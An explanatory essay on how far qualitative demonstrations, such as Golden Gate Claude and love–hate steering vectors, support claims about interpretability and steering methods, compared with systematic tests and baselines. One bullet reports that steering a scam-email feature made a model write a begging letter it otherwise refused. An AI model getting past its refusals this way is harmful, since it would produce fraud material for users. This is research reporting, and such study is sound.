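# Qualitative demonstrations as evidence for AI alignment methods

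## What is a qualitative demonstration, and what can it be evidence for?

In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic put a version of its chatbot Claude online for 24 hours. The company's researchers had altered the model's internal activity so that most conversations drifted towards the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

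This is a qualitative demonstration, which shows a method's effect on a few chosen examples and lets the audience judge by looking. A systematic test measures the effect on cases that the researchers chose by a rule fixed in advance. Preferably, it also compares the results with a baseline, a simpler or standard method that the new one has to match or beat. To test the bridge chatbot systematically, someone could write 300 questions before working with the model, define what counts as an answer about the bridge, and count the answers that meet the definition. They could then ask an ordinary Claude the same questions, with a typed instruction to keep talking about the bridge.

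A qualitative demonstration differs from a systematic test in how researchers select the cases. Numbers don't distinguish the two, because a demonstration can include precise measurements of a single example and a systematic test can rely on human judgement of every answer. Researchers who show their best examples without saying how many they examined or how the rest looked are cherry-picking, even if they act in good faith. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that visual inspection can lead to unintentional cherry-picking.

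### Why the famous demonstrations come from interpretability

An alignment method is a technique for getting an AI system to behave as its developers and users intend, or for checking whether it does. The standard methods work on behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as still relying on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and careful selection of training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) repeats the usual complaint that such training can produce good behaviour on the surface without guaranteeing anything about the reasoning underneath.

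Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, aims to close that gap. If researchers could identify the internal signs of deception, they could check for them directly instead of waiting for the model to deceive somebody.

Interpretability also produces most of the well-known demonstrations, partly because a modern language model computes an enormous quantity of numbers for even a short passage, and nobody knows which summary of them to trust. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that researchers can hardly work with data on this scale unless they reduce it to a summary statistic or build custom, often interactive, displays. The field has therefore long relied on visualisation. Another reason is that interpretability has no agreed standard of success, whereas new methods elsewhere in machine learning, as Orgad and colleagues point out, have to show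 gains on established benchmarks. So a striking picture or a strange chatbot does more to persuade readers than it would in a field with benchmark scores.

### What the methods do

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then transforms. The lists these layers produce are called activations. The activation for one token at one layer is typically a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

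Trying to work out what makes each number in such a list large mostly fails, because each number is the output of a single artificial neuron, which often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to directions in the space. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the research behind the bridge chatbot, builds on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) finds good support for the weak form of the linear representation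 hypothesis, that some concepts have directions. The strong form, that all concepts do, is false for at least some models.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding features without deciding beforehand what they should be. It is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

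Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is the non-negative weight on that feature, and $\mathbf{e}$ is the error, the part of the activation that the sum doesn't reproduce. SAEs used in practice also add a constant offset, which is zero in the example below. Training reduces the error while penalising the total weight, so nearly all the weights are zero for any given token.

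Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers, and a dictionary of three features:

- bridges: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- French text: (0, 0, 1)
- insults: (0.8, −0.6, 0)

Suppose a token in a French sentence about a bridge produces the activation (3.4, 3.7, 2). The SAE writes it as

$$5\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 2\,(0,\,0,\,1) + 0\,(0.8,\,-0.6,\,0) + (0.4,\,-0.3,\,0)$$

This decomposition has a good deal of bridge, some French, no insult, and a small error. The error is exactly half a unit of the insult direction. The part of the SAE that sets the weights has a cut-off for each feature, and in this example half a unit of insult fell below it, so the list of active features omits insult even though the activation contains a trace of it.

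Real dictionaries have many more features than the activations have dimensions. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the sums of the active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

Naming a feature is a separate step from this procedure. A person or another language model reads the texts on which the feature is most active and writes a label such as "bridges". Sharkey and colleagues argue that such a label is a hypothesis that still needs to be checked, and they criticize researchers in the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions.

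Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In the toy model, raising the weight on bridges from 5 to 15 adds (6, 8, 0) to the activation, which becomes (9.4, 11.7, 2). The later layers then work from this new activation. The bridge chatbot was steered with one feature.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property of the input or output. To build one for bridges, a researcher collects texts that do and don't mention bridges and fits a rule to their activations, such as "0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second exceeds 3". The toy activation scores 5, so the probe detects a bridge. Unlike an SAE, a probe detects only properties that someone has chosen to label. As Sawant and Krejčí note, detecting information in a layer doesn't show how the model uses it, and the model may not use it at all.

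A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out a particular computation. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". One component matches the second "Aunt" to the first, another copies the word that followed the first "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". Researchers usually publish circuits as diagrams and features as galleries, which are selections of features shown next to the inputs that activate them.

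### One feature, three claims

Suppose a team trains an SAE on a chatbot and finds a feature that it labels "flattery". The 20 passages on which the feature is most active are all gushing, insincere praise. The team then asks the chatbot for an opinion of a bad poem. Normally the chatbot calls the poem luminous. When the team turns down the flattery feature, the chatbot mentions that the second verse doesn't scan. The team publishes the 20 passages and the two replies.

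An existence claim is the claim that an effect occurs at least once. Here, the claim is that the model contains a direction whose strongest activations fall on flattery, and that turning it down made at least one reply more frank. The published material nearly establishes this, but the team still needs to rule out a trivial explanation. Sharkey and colleagues report that reading the most activating texts often yields a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. The team should therefore show that a random direction doesn't give an equally neat set of passages, and that the model still calls the poem luminous after an equally large push along a random direction. If both checks succeed, later failures can't make the existence claim false.

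The wording of a claim has to match what the team did, though. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with the example of refusal, where a chatbot declines harmful requests. If researchers have only observed that certain activations in a layer accompany refusals, they can conclude that refusal can be predicted from that layer. If they have changed the activations and the refusal rate moved, they can conclude that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tried. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. Similarly, the 20 passages show a correlation and the poem shows one effect of one intervention, and neither is enough to claim that the team has found "the model's flattery mechanism".

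A typicality claim is the claim that the examples shown resemble most cases of their kind. Say the team now runs the chatbot over 100,000 passages. The feature is active on 2,000 of them, but readers find that only 600 of these are flattery. The others are birthday wishes, thank-you notes and warm restaurant reviews. The corpus contains 2,400 flattering passages in all, so the feature missed 1,800. Researchers use "specificity" for how often the concept is present when the feature is active (here 30%) and "sensitivity" for how often the feature is active when the concept is present (here 25%). The top 20 passages were real, but they were not typical of what the feature responds to. Examples of steering may also be atypical. Suppose the team writes 200 requests for an opinion before looking at any answers. Turning the feature down removes the flattery from 50 replies and leaves the other 150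 as flattering as before.

A typicality claim therefore needs a sample drawn by rule, with the failures counted. It also needs a specified population, such as the passages that activate this feature, the prompts on which people might steer with it, or the other features in the dictionary. Good results on one population don't carry over to the others. Templeton and colleagues presented their first four features, including the bridge feature, only as evidence that interpretable features exist. They assessed how interpretable most features are in a separate analysis of a random sample.

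It also helps to know how long it took to find a success, because the difficulty of finding one is a useful signal of how reliably a tool helps. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning and found that authors seldom described how they had arrived at the successes they presented.

A usefulness claim says that a method does a task people care about at least as well as the available alternatives. Suppose the task is to stop the chatbot from flattering, and the baseline is one typed sentence, "Do not flatter the user". On the same 200 requests, the sentence removes the flattery from 150 replies, while steering with the feature removes it from 50. The usefulness claim is false, and it would still be false if steering had worked on 140. Subramonyam and Hullman make a similar distinction. They treat a scenario in which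 a tool seems to help as an "existence proof", whereas a claim that the tool helps on average requires more cases and a comparison with what experts would do without it. Orgad and colleagues would add that the method should work across different settings and repeated runs and leave the model's other abilities intact.

A method can be useful even when the examples shown for it aren't typical in every sense, so the three claims don't each depend on the one before. An SAE could yield a dictionary in which most features are unreadable but one exposes a dangerous fault that no other method finds. That dictionary would be worth having, though showing only its readable features would still mislead people about the rest.

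### What hangs on the difference

Someone who has seen the poem and has to decide whether to give the flattery team more people and computing power needs different evidence depending on the plan. An existence claim is enough to justify having two researchers spend a month finding out what the feature does. Training dictionaries for the whole model is a much larger commitment. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs and their relatives require a separate network for every layer, typically with more parameters than the original model has at that layer. Work on that scale makes sense if the next thousand features will resemble the one in the demonstration, which is a typicality claim. Shipping the method as the chatbot's defence against flattery presupposes usefulness. On the invented numbers, a company that went straight from the poem to the product would have ended up with a slower, more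 expensive and less effective defence than a five-word instruction.

An early demonstration can justify more research well before it justifies relying on the method, so it would be the opposite mistake to refuse all funding until someone proves the method useful. Olah and Jermyn give the example of the discovery of cells, a qualitative result that took many decades to lead to counting white blood cells in cancer research. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge itself by practical results, but they also call exploratory work imperative.

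This confusion becomes dangerous when people rely on a feature, because some uses of interpretability depend on the feature being inactive. For example, an auditor might check for flattery by watching the feature. In the corpus above, 2.4% of passages are flattering. When the feature is active, the chance of flattery rises to 30%, which is informative. When it is inactive, the chance falls only to about 1.8% (1,800 passages out of 98,000), so the auditor learns almost nothing. No one could have inferred this from the 20 passages and the poem. The same arithmetic applies if the auditor is checking for deception to decide whether a model is safe to release.

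## What did Golden Gate Claude show, and what did later measurement find?

The flattery feature is fictional, but Golden Gate Claude has a similar history. Anthropic introduced it in May 2024 with a few striking replies. In October, the company published a systematic test of steering with 29 other features, and the results were much more mixed. Both publications concern Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from March 2024.

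### Finding and clamping the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million of the 34 million features became active in a sample of ten million tokens. That was still too many to read through, so the researchers searched for the ones they wanted. They gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed the features with the highest activation on the word "Bridge". The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first, followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

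The researchers found the same feature by searching with a photograph of the bridge, after discarding features that also responded to a picture of Taylor Swift. This is impressive because they had trained the dictionary on text alone.

To steer with a feature, Templeton and colleagues clamped it, which means that they fixed its weight at a value of their choice. They left the other weights and the error as they were, so the new activation is

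$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is the imposed value and $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction. They did this at every token, including the tokens of the user's question.

Clamping moves a token less if it already activates the feature, so every token ends up with the same amount of "bridge". In the toy model, suppose 8 is the highest bridge weight that any text produces. Clamping at ten times this maximum sets $c$ to 80. The token from the French sentence has a bridge weight of 5, so it moves 75 units along (0.6, 0.8, 0), from (3.4, 3.7, 2) to (48.4, 63.7, 2). The French component is still 2, but it's now a tiny part of the activation. The imbalance is presumably milder in real activations, which combine far more features.

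In the paper's bridge example, the feature was clamped to ten times its maximum, and the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results typically required values outside the range that ordinary text produces. They suspected this was because a feature normally becomes active together with related ones, whereas clamping changes it alone. The strength needed varied from feature to feature, and values of 100 times the maximum typically reduced the output to nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Someone therefore has to choose the strength for each feature, and the right choice may not carry over to other models. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, got almost nothing but gibberish at comparable multiples on a small open model.

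### The paper's own tests

Besides printing the best passages, Templeton and colleagues sampled roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, including the bridge feature. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well each text matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Texts with strong activations matched well. Weaker activations were less specific, and for the bridge feature they included text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The researchers were not very concerned, since the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They had picked these four features for their straightforward meanings, so we can't generalize the grades to the rest of the dictionary.

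Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, the researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence. This is encouraging, but a sentence that names and describes the bridge is about the easiest possible test.

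The steering experiments in the paper covered far more than the bridge:

- With a feature for errors in code at 3 times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a program that had no error. At −5 times, it gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.
- With a feature for sycophantic praise at 5 times its maximum, the model hailed a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" as an unmatched genius. Unsteered, it pointed out that the saying is old.
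- With a feature for scam emails at 10 times its maximum, the model wrote a begging letter that it otherwise declined to write.
- When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it claimed to have done so. With a feature for inner conflict at twice its maximum, it revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

Each of these results shows, on one prompt or a few, that an effect can occur. They are not trivial, because the researchers intervened on texts where the features were inactive and the effects still roughly matched the features' labels. Some of the results were fragile. In one variant the model rewrote the faulty program correctly, but Templeton and colleagues describe that behaviour as sensitive to the details of the prompt.

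The researchers also tried a simpler way of steering on seven features. For each feature, they took one or two texts with the concept and one or two without it, subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's, and steered along the difference. This worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five. The comparison favours the features, because the researchers chose cases where feature steering was already known to succeed and gave the simpler method only a few examples. They acknowledge that such methods might do as well or better with more examples. They didn't compare steering with an ordinary typed instruction.

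*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) says plainly that "the present work does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". It also warns that the whole approach could mislead people if a feature's effects differ from what its activating texts suggest, though it reports no evidence of this.

### Twenty-four hours in public

Later that week Anthropic added a bridge icon to its website that let anyone talk to the altered model. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) asked it for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels and posted the reply on his blog. The ingredients included a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks and a gallon of seawater, and one step was to let the fog roll in. A notice under the reply warned users not to expect reasonable responses.

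The claims in Anthropic's announcement need different kinds of evidence. Two of them are that the model has a feature that becomes active on mentions and pictures of the bridge, and that turning this feature up changes the model's replies. Both are existence claims, and the paper and the chatbot together establish them.

Anthropic also wrote that the altered model's replies to most queries start to mention the bridge. The claim is probably true, and a public release tests it better than a few printed conversations because strangers choose the questions. But Anthropic published no count, and the conversations people shared were presumably chosen because they were funny.

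In the announcement, Anthropic contrasted the method with fine-tuning and with a system prompt (a standing instruction attached to every conversation). Its best-known phrase described the method as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The phrase fairly describes the intervention, which altered only one of the millions of weights in the sum. As a description of the effect, it would be a typicality claim that steering changes what the feature's label names and little else, whatever the prompt. The paper hadn't tested that claim, and the pretzel recipe suggests it didn't hold for the bridge chatbot.

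In the same passage, Anthropic explained how steering's mechanism differs from that of the standard methods, but did not compare how well the methods work. A reader could easily mistake this explanation for a claim about usefulness. On usefulness, Anthropic explicitly said only that it believed the work "could help make AI models safer" with further research.

Anthropic also said that finding and altering such features made it more confident that it was "beginning to understand how large language models really work". This is a very broad typicality claim, since it generalizes from the features the researchers found to language models in general. Golden Gate Claude can support it only slightly, and most of the evidence would have to come from features that nobody chose for their appeal.

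### Twenty-nine features under test

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues investigated three questions that Golden Gate Claude had left open: whether steering changes behaviour reliably on quantitative tests, whether it damages the model's other abilities, and whether a feature's effects can be predicted from the contexts that activate it.

The researchers chose 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics. The bridge feature wasn't among them, so the study tested the steering method rather than Golden Gate Claude itself. They measured abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which scores nine kinds of social bias, and a set of questions about abortion and immigration on which people reasonably differ. They steered the model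 by adding a multiple of a feature's direction, at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and sampled ten answers to each question.

Accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Accuracy on PubMedQA followed a similar pattern. Durmus and colleagues call this range the "sweet spot" and were surprised to find the same one for all 29 features. A common safe range would make the method easier to use, because people wouldn't have to set the steering strength separately for every feature.

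The October paper refers readers to the May paper for the details of steering, and the May paper measures steering strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation. If the October paper uses the same unit, the bridge and scam email demonstrations, each at 10 times the maximum, lie well outside the range in which steering the 29 features left the model's abilities intact. Nobody has published an MMLU score for the bridge setting, and the announcement doesn't give the strength used in the public chatbot. But the settings that make a demonstration vivid may well be unusable in a product.

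One of the 29 features can be compared directly with the earlier demonstrations. In May, Templeton and colleagues had tested a feature for awareness of gender bias in professions by asking the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered completions with both "he" and "she". With the feature at 5 times its maximum, it chose feminine pronouns and remarked that nursing has historically been a female profession. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, repeated the example and got much the same result at 5 times the maximum. At 12 times, the model discussed women in elementary teaching instead of answering.

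The demonstration holds up so far, but on BBQ, moving the same feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13% (Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points). The larger effect was on age, which the label doesn't mention. Someone who saw "gender bias awareness" in a list of features could reasonably turn it up to reduce bias, and would have increased it instead. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the steered model may bring up gender so much that the test counts its answers as more biased. They add that an automatic label gives the topic of the texts that activate a feature but doesn't show which way the feature pushes the model's output.

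The results on political questions were also mixed, and some were predictable. Increasing the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, while the same change to a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47. The left-wing feature also reduced anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero.

The feature meant to represent immigration moved the immigration answers by only 3.9 points, while the anti-abortion feature moved them by 21.6. A caption in the post wrongly calls the anti-abortion feature's effect on these answers the largest of all, because features for left-wing ideologies, awareness of discrimination and political neutrality each moved them by 24 or 25 points. This error doesn't affect the comparison with the immigration feature. That feature's full label, in the appendix, is about immigrants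 or foreigners taking jobs from native workers. This is a much narrower idea than immigration, so shortening the label to "immigration" would overstate what the feature could do.

Turning up either of two features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple Perspectives", tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories within the safe range. At a strength of 5, "Multiple Perspectives" lowered the overall score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without changing accuracy on the test. "Neutrality and Impartiality" slightly lowered accuracy.

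This is the best evidence for usefulness in either publication, because it comes from a defined set of questions and includes a check for damage. However, Durmus and colleagues noticed these two features after looking at all 29, so the result needs a fresh test. The list also contains a second feature labelled for impartiality and another for balanced viewpoints, and the post singles out only one of each pair. Still, a fall across nine categories is hard to attribute to chance.

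Anthropic acknowledged the limits of the evaluation. Multiple-choice questions capture a narrow slice of behaviour, and a steered model might act differently in a long conversation. With ten samples per question, the scores fluctuate visibly even near a strength of zero, so the true size of a 3.9-point change is uncertain, though a 21.6-point change is much harder to explain as noise. The researchers tested only 29 features, a tiny fraction of the dictionary, and chose them by topic, so the results don't show how often features in general have off-target effects. They do show that these effects can be large and that a developer would have to check for them.

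### Compared with typing an instruction

The October evaluation also included a preliminary version of the baseline that the May paper lacked. Durmus and colleagues wrote five instructions about abortion and five about immigration, each a short paragraph telling the unsteered model what it believes, and asked it the same political questions.

| Instruction | Answers against abortion | Answers against immigration |
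|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65% | 24.2% |
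| Cautious about immigration | 51.85% | 51.9% |
| Strongly against immigration | 51.0% | 55.2% |

Instructions have off-target effects too. The model gives anti-immigration answers 51% of the time when told to be generally against abortion, compared with 16% when told to be generally for abortion rights. Unexpectedly, the "strongly against" instruction yields fewer anti-abortion answers than the "generally against" one, and Durmus and colleagues offer no explanation.

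On the intended topic, the two abortion instructions at the extremes produced results 55 points apart, close to the 50 points the anti-abortion feature achieved. The immigration instructions at the extremes produced results 49 points apart, against 3.9 for the immigration feature. Durmus and colleagues judged the two methods broadly comparable in how strongly they affected the intended topic and how far they spilled over into others, and said the better choice probably depends on the use.

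That seems a reasonable reading of a small experiment, and it counts somewhat against steering. Steering would have to do something that instructions can't to be worth the extra effort, and these figures neither show such an advantage nor rule one out. The researchers wrote only ten instructions, included no row for the model without instructions, and didn't try prompting against the nine kinds of bias where the two neutrality features had done well.

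### Why a feature's inputs need not predict its effects

Templeton and colleagues described this failure as a possibility in May, and by October it had been observed. It can happen because the inputs that activate a feature and the effects of steering with it depend on different parts of the system.

Whether a feature is active on a text depends on the SAE and its cut-off. The effect of steering depends on the later layers of the model, and on what they do with the feature's direction. For a small push, the change in the model's preference for one answer over another is roughly

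$$(c - f(\mathbf{x}))\;\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ records how sensitive that preference is to each number in the activation. A label rests on texts where $f(\mathbf{x})$ is large, and those are no direct evidence about $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}$. The training of the SAE doesn't close the gap, because it takes no account of the model's answers.

An invented example shows how an anti-abortion feature could change answers about immigration without being active on text about immigration. Suppose each activation consists of three numbers. The first is high for conservative political writing of any kind, the second for pregnancy and the third for foreign workers. The anti-abortion feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the SAE computes its weight as 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second, minus 2, or zero if the result is negative. A conservative article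 on immigration has the activation (2, 0, 3). The result is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, so the feature is inactive, and people who read the texts that activate it won't see this article.

Suppose the later layers calculate a score for the anti-immigration answer by adding 0.5 times the first number to 0.1 times the third. Steering with the anti-abortion feature at a strength of 5 adds (4, 3, 0) and raises the score by 2. Steering at the same strength with a feature for foreign workers, whose direction is (0, 0, 1), adds (0, 0, 5) and raises it by 0.5. The anti-abortion feature has four times the effect because its direction includes a general component that the later layers use on many political questions. Anthropic suspected something similar when it mentioned underlying correlations between concepts, but it didn't trace the mechanism in the model.

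The effects of strong steering are even harder to predict, because the approximation above holds only for small changes. At several times the maximum, the later layers receive activations that no ordinary text produces, and Durmus and colleagues wonder whether such states are "ungrammatical" for the model. They applied steering to the question as well as the answer, so it may also have distorted how the model processed the question.

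A feature's label seems to be a decent first guess about the topic that steering will bring up. Steering with the anti-abortion feature did increase anti-abortion answers, and steering with the bridge feature did produce talk of the bridge. But a label is a poor guide to whether a bias will rise or fall, and to what else will change.

### Steering at Anthropic since

The October figures come from Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, and steering may perform differently on its successors. Anthropic concluded at the time that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that a steered model would need careful evaluation before deployment.

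Anthropic has continued to work with the technique, inviting developers to apply for a Beta Steering API that would let them adjust some of Claude's internal features. On the undated sign-up form, Anthropic described the service as experimental, barred its use in production systems and customer-facing apps, and reserved the right to discontinue it at any time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* confirms the offer.

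Researchers have also continued to use steering to study models. Anthropic researchers later identified directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used steering to test whether those directions influence the model's behaviour, according to *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, an independent attempt to repeat the work on an open model. Templeton and colleagues had a similar purpose in May 2024, when they wrote that they were trying to establish what features cause, not to improve steering for its own sake.

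## Do striking steering outputs predict reliable control of a model?

The other common way to steer a model is simpler and doesn't need an SAE. Templeton and colleagues tried it on seven features. Researchers take the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without a concept or behaviour, such as flattery. They add a multiple of this difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations.

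Most tests of the method use multiple-choice questions. In the version that Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, each question $x_i$ appears twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour, $y_i^+$, and once with the answer that doesn't, $y_i^-$. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations at the answer token:

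$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i^+) - \mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, and a researcher wants a flattery vector from three questions about bad poems.

| Question | Flattering answer | Frank answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (1, −1) | (1, 4) |

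The average difference is (2, 2). With a multiplier of 1.5, steering adds (3, 3), which changes a new question's activation from (1, 2) to (4, 5) before it reaches the later layers. A multiplier of −1.5 changes it to (−2, −1) instead, which should make the model more frank.

The effect of adding $\mathbf{v}$ depends on the later layers, as it did with SAE features. If $\mathbf{g}$ again records how sensitive the model's preference for the flattering answer is to each number, a multiplier of $\lambda$ changes that preference by roughly $\lambda\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. On a question where $\mathbf{g}$ is (1, 0.5), the preference rises by 3 per unit of multiplier. On a question where $\mathbf{g}$ is (0.5, −1), it falls by 1, so a larger multiplier makes the model less inclined to flatter. The average change over the two questions is still +1, so a researcher who looked only at the average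 would conclude that the vector works.

### From "Hate" to "Love"

The best-known early examples come from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, activation addition, needs only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "love" vector. They then added a multiple of this vector near the start of a new prompt, "I hate you because". Without steering, the model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

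Turner and colleagues tried different contrast pairs until they found ones that worked. For each demonstration, they generated three completions with steering and three without, then printed the pair of completions they found most compelling in an appendix. Of 12 vectors that they thought showed a distinct ability, they dropped one because its first three completions were unusually unimpressive. They put all three completions for each published example online. Readers can therefore compare the printed completion with the other two, but can't tell how many contrast pairs failed before the published ones worked.

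They also printed some failures. When they used "Love" without subtracting "Hate", the model continued the same prompt with "you're a jerk" and more abuse. A wedding vector at a strength of 100 produced broken sentences about a wedding. Small choices in building the vector evidently matter a great deal, which readers couldn't tell from the successful pair alone.

The paper's systematic tests also show that some of the demonstrations were more typical than others. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Changing the sentiment of a text was harder. Turner and colleagues tested whether the love–hate vector would make Llama 3 continue 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment. On negative reviews, the model wrote positive continuations 67% of the time with steering and 42% without.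 On positive reviews, it wrote negative continuations 27% of the time with steering and 14% without. These effects are real, but probably smaller than a reader of the love–hate pair would have expected. Steering also made the text less fluent.

Steering beat prompting in most of these comparisons. On OPT, an older model not trained to follow instructions, prompting raised the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200, while steering lowered it to 0.112. The prompting figures came from earlier work by other researchers. Beating such a weak baseline is little evidence that steering would beat prompting on current chatbots, which companies train extensively to follow prompts.

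### Inputs that steer in reverse

Tan and colleagues tested how often a vector works on the individual inputs behind an average. They used 40 datasets, most of them about personality and opinions, and picked the personality sets at random within each category. For each dataset, they built a vector from some of the questions and tested it on others, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each test question, they measured the model's preference for the target answer at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. The two toy questions above have steerabilities of 3 and −1.

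For every behaviour, Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the inputs. Some of these reversals may be tiny, since any slope below zero counts. But in some datasets the inputs formed two separate clusters, one with negative steerability, which is hard to explain as noise.

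Part of the explanation is a bias toward particular answer labels. Each question had answers labelled A and B, and the researchers had randomised which letter went with the target behaviour, so the vectors shouldn't have favoured either. Yet they often worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, and that letter varied between datasets. A similar bias appeared when the answers were "Yes" and "No". A demonstration that happened to use the favoured letter would look excellent. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others.

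The vectors held up better when the prompts changed. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and steering mostly continued to work well on the datasets where it had worked well before (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), although it became weaker on average. Steering also tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. That relationship was weak but unfavourable, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

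Multiple-choice questions on two models are a narrow test. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from prompts written in seven ways. All seven steered in the intended direction on average, but their effects varied greatly between inputs, and many individual effects went the wrong way. They also found that steering works better when the differences averaged into the vector point in similar directions. In the toy table, the first two differences have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 would mean exactly parallel, while the first and third have a similarity of 0.54. A researcher can calculate this before steering anything, and would have reason to distrust the toy vector.

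The problem extends to other techniques. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three of them on a wide range of open models. DoLa compares the predictions of early and late layers when choosing each token. Function vectors and task vectors take activations from worked examples and use them to make the model perform the same task on a new input. The paper found all three "extremely brittle across models and tasks". It covers more models than Tan and colleagues did, but it doesn't test contrastive steering. A more recent thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), treats the unreliable effects of contrastive vectors as established and looks for their causes in the activations.

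### Steering against prompting and finetuning

A steering vector that fails on many inputs could still be worth using if the alternatives failed more often. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench* to compare them on the same task. They tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google, and sampled 500 concepts for each layer from the published labels of SAE features. Each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

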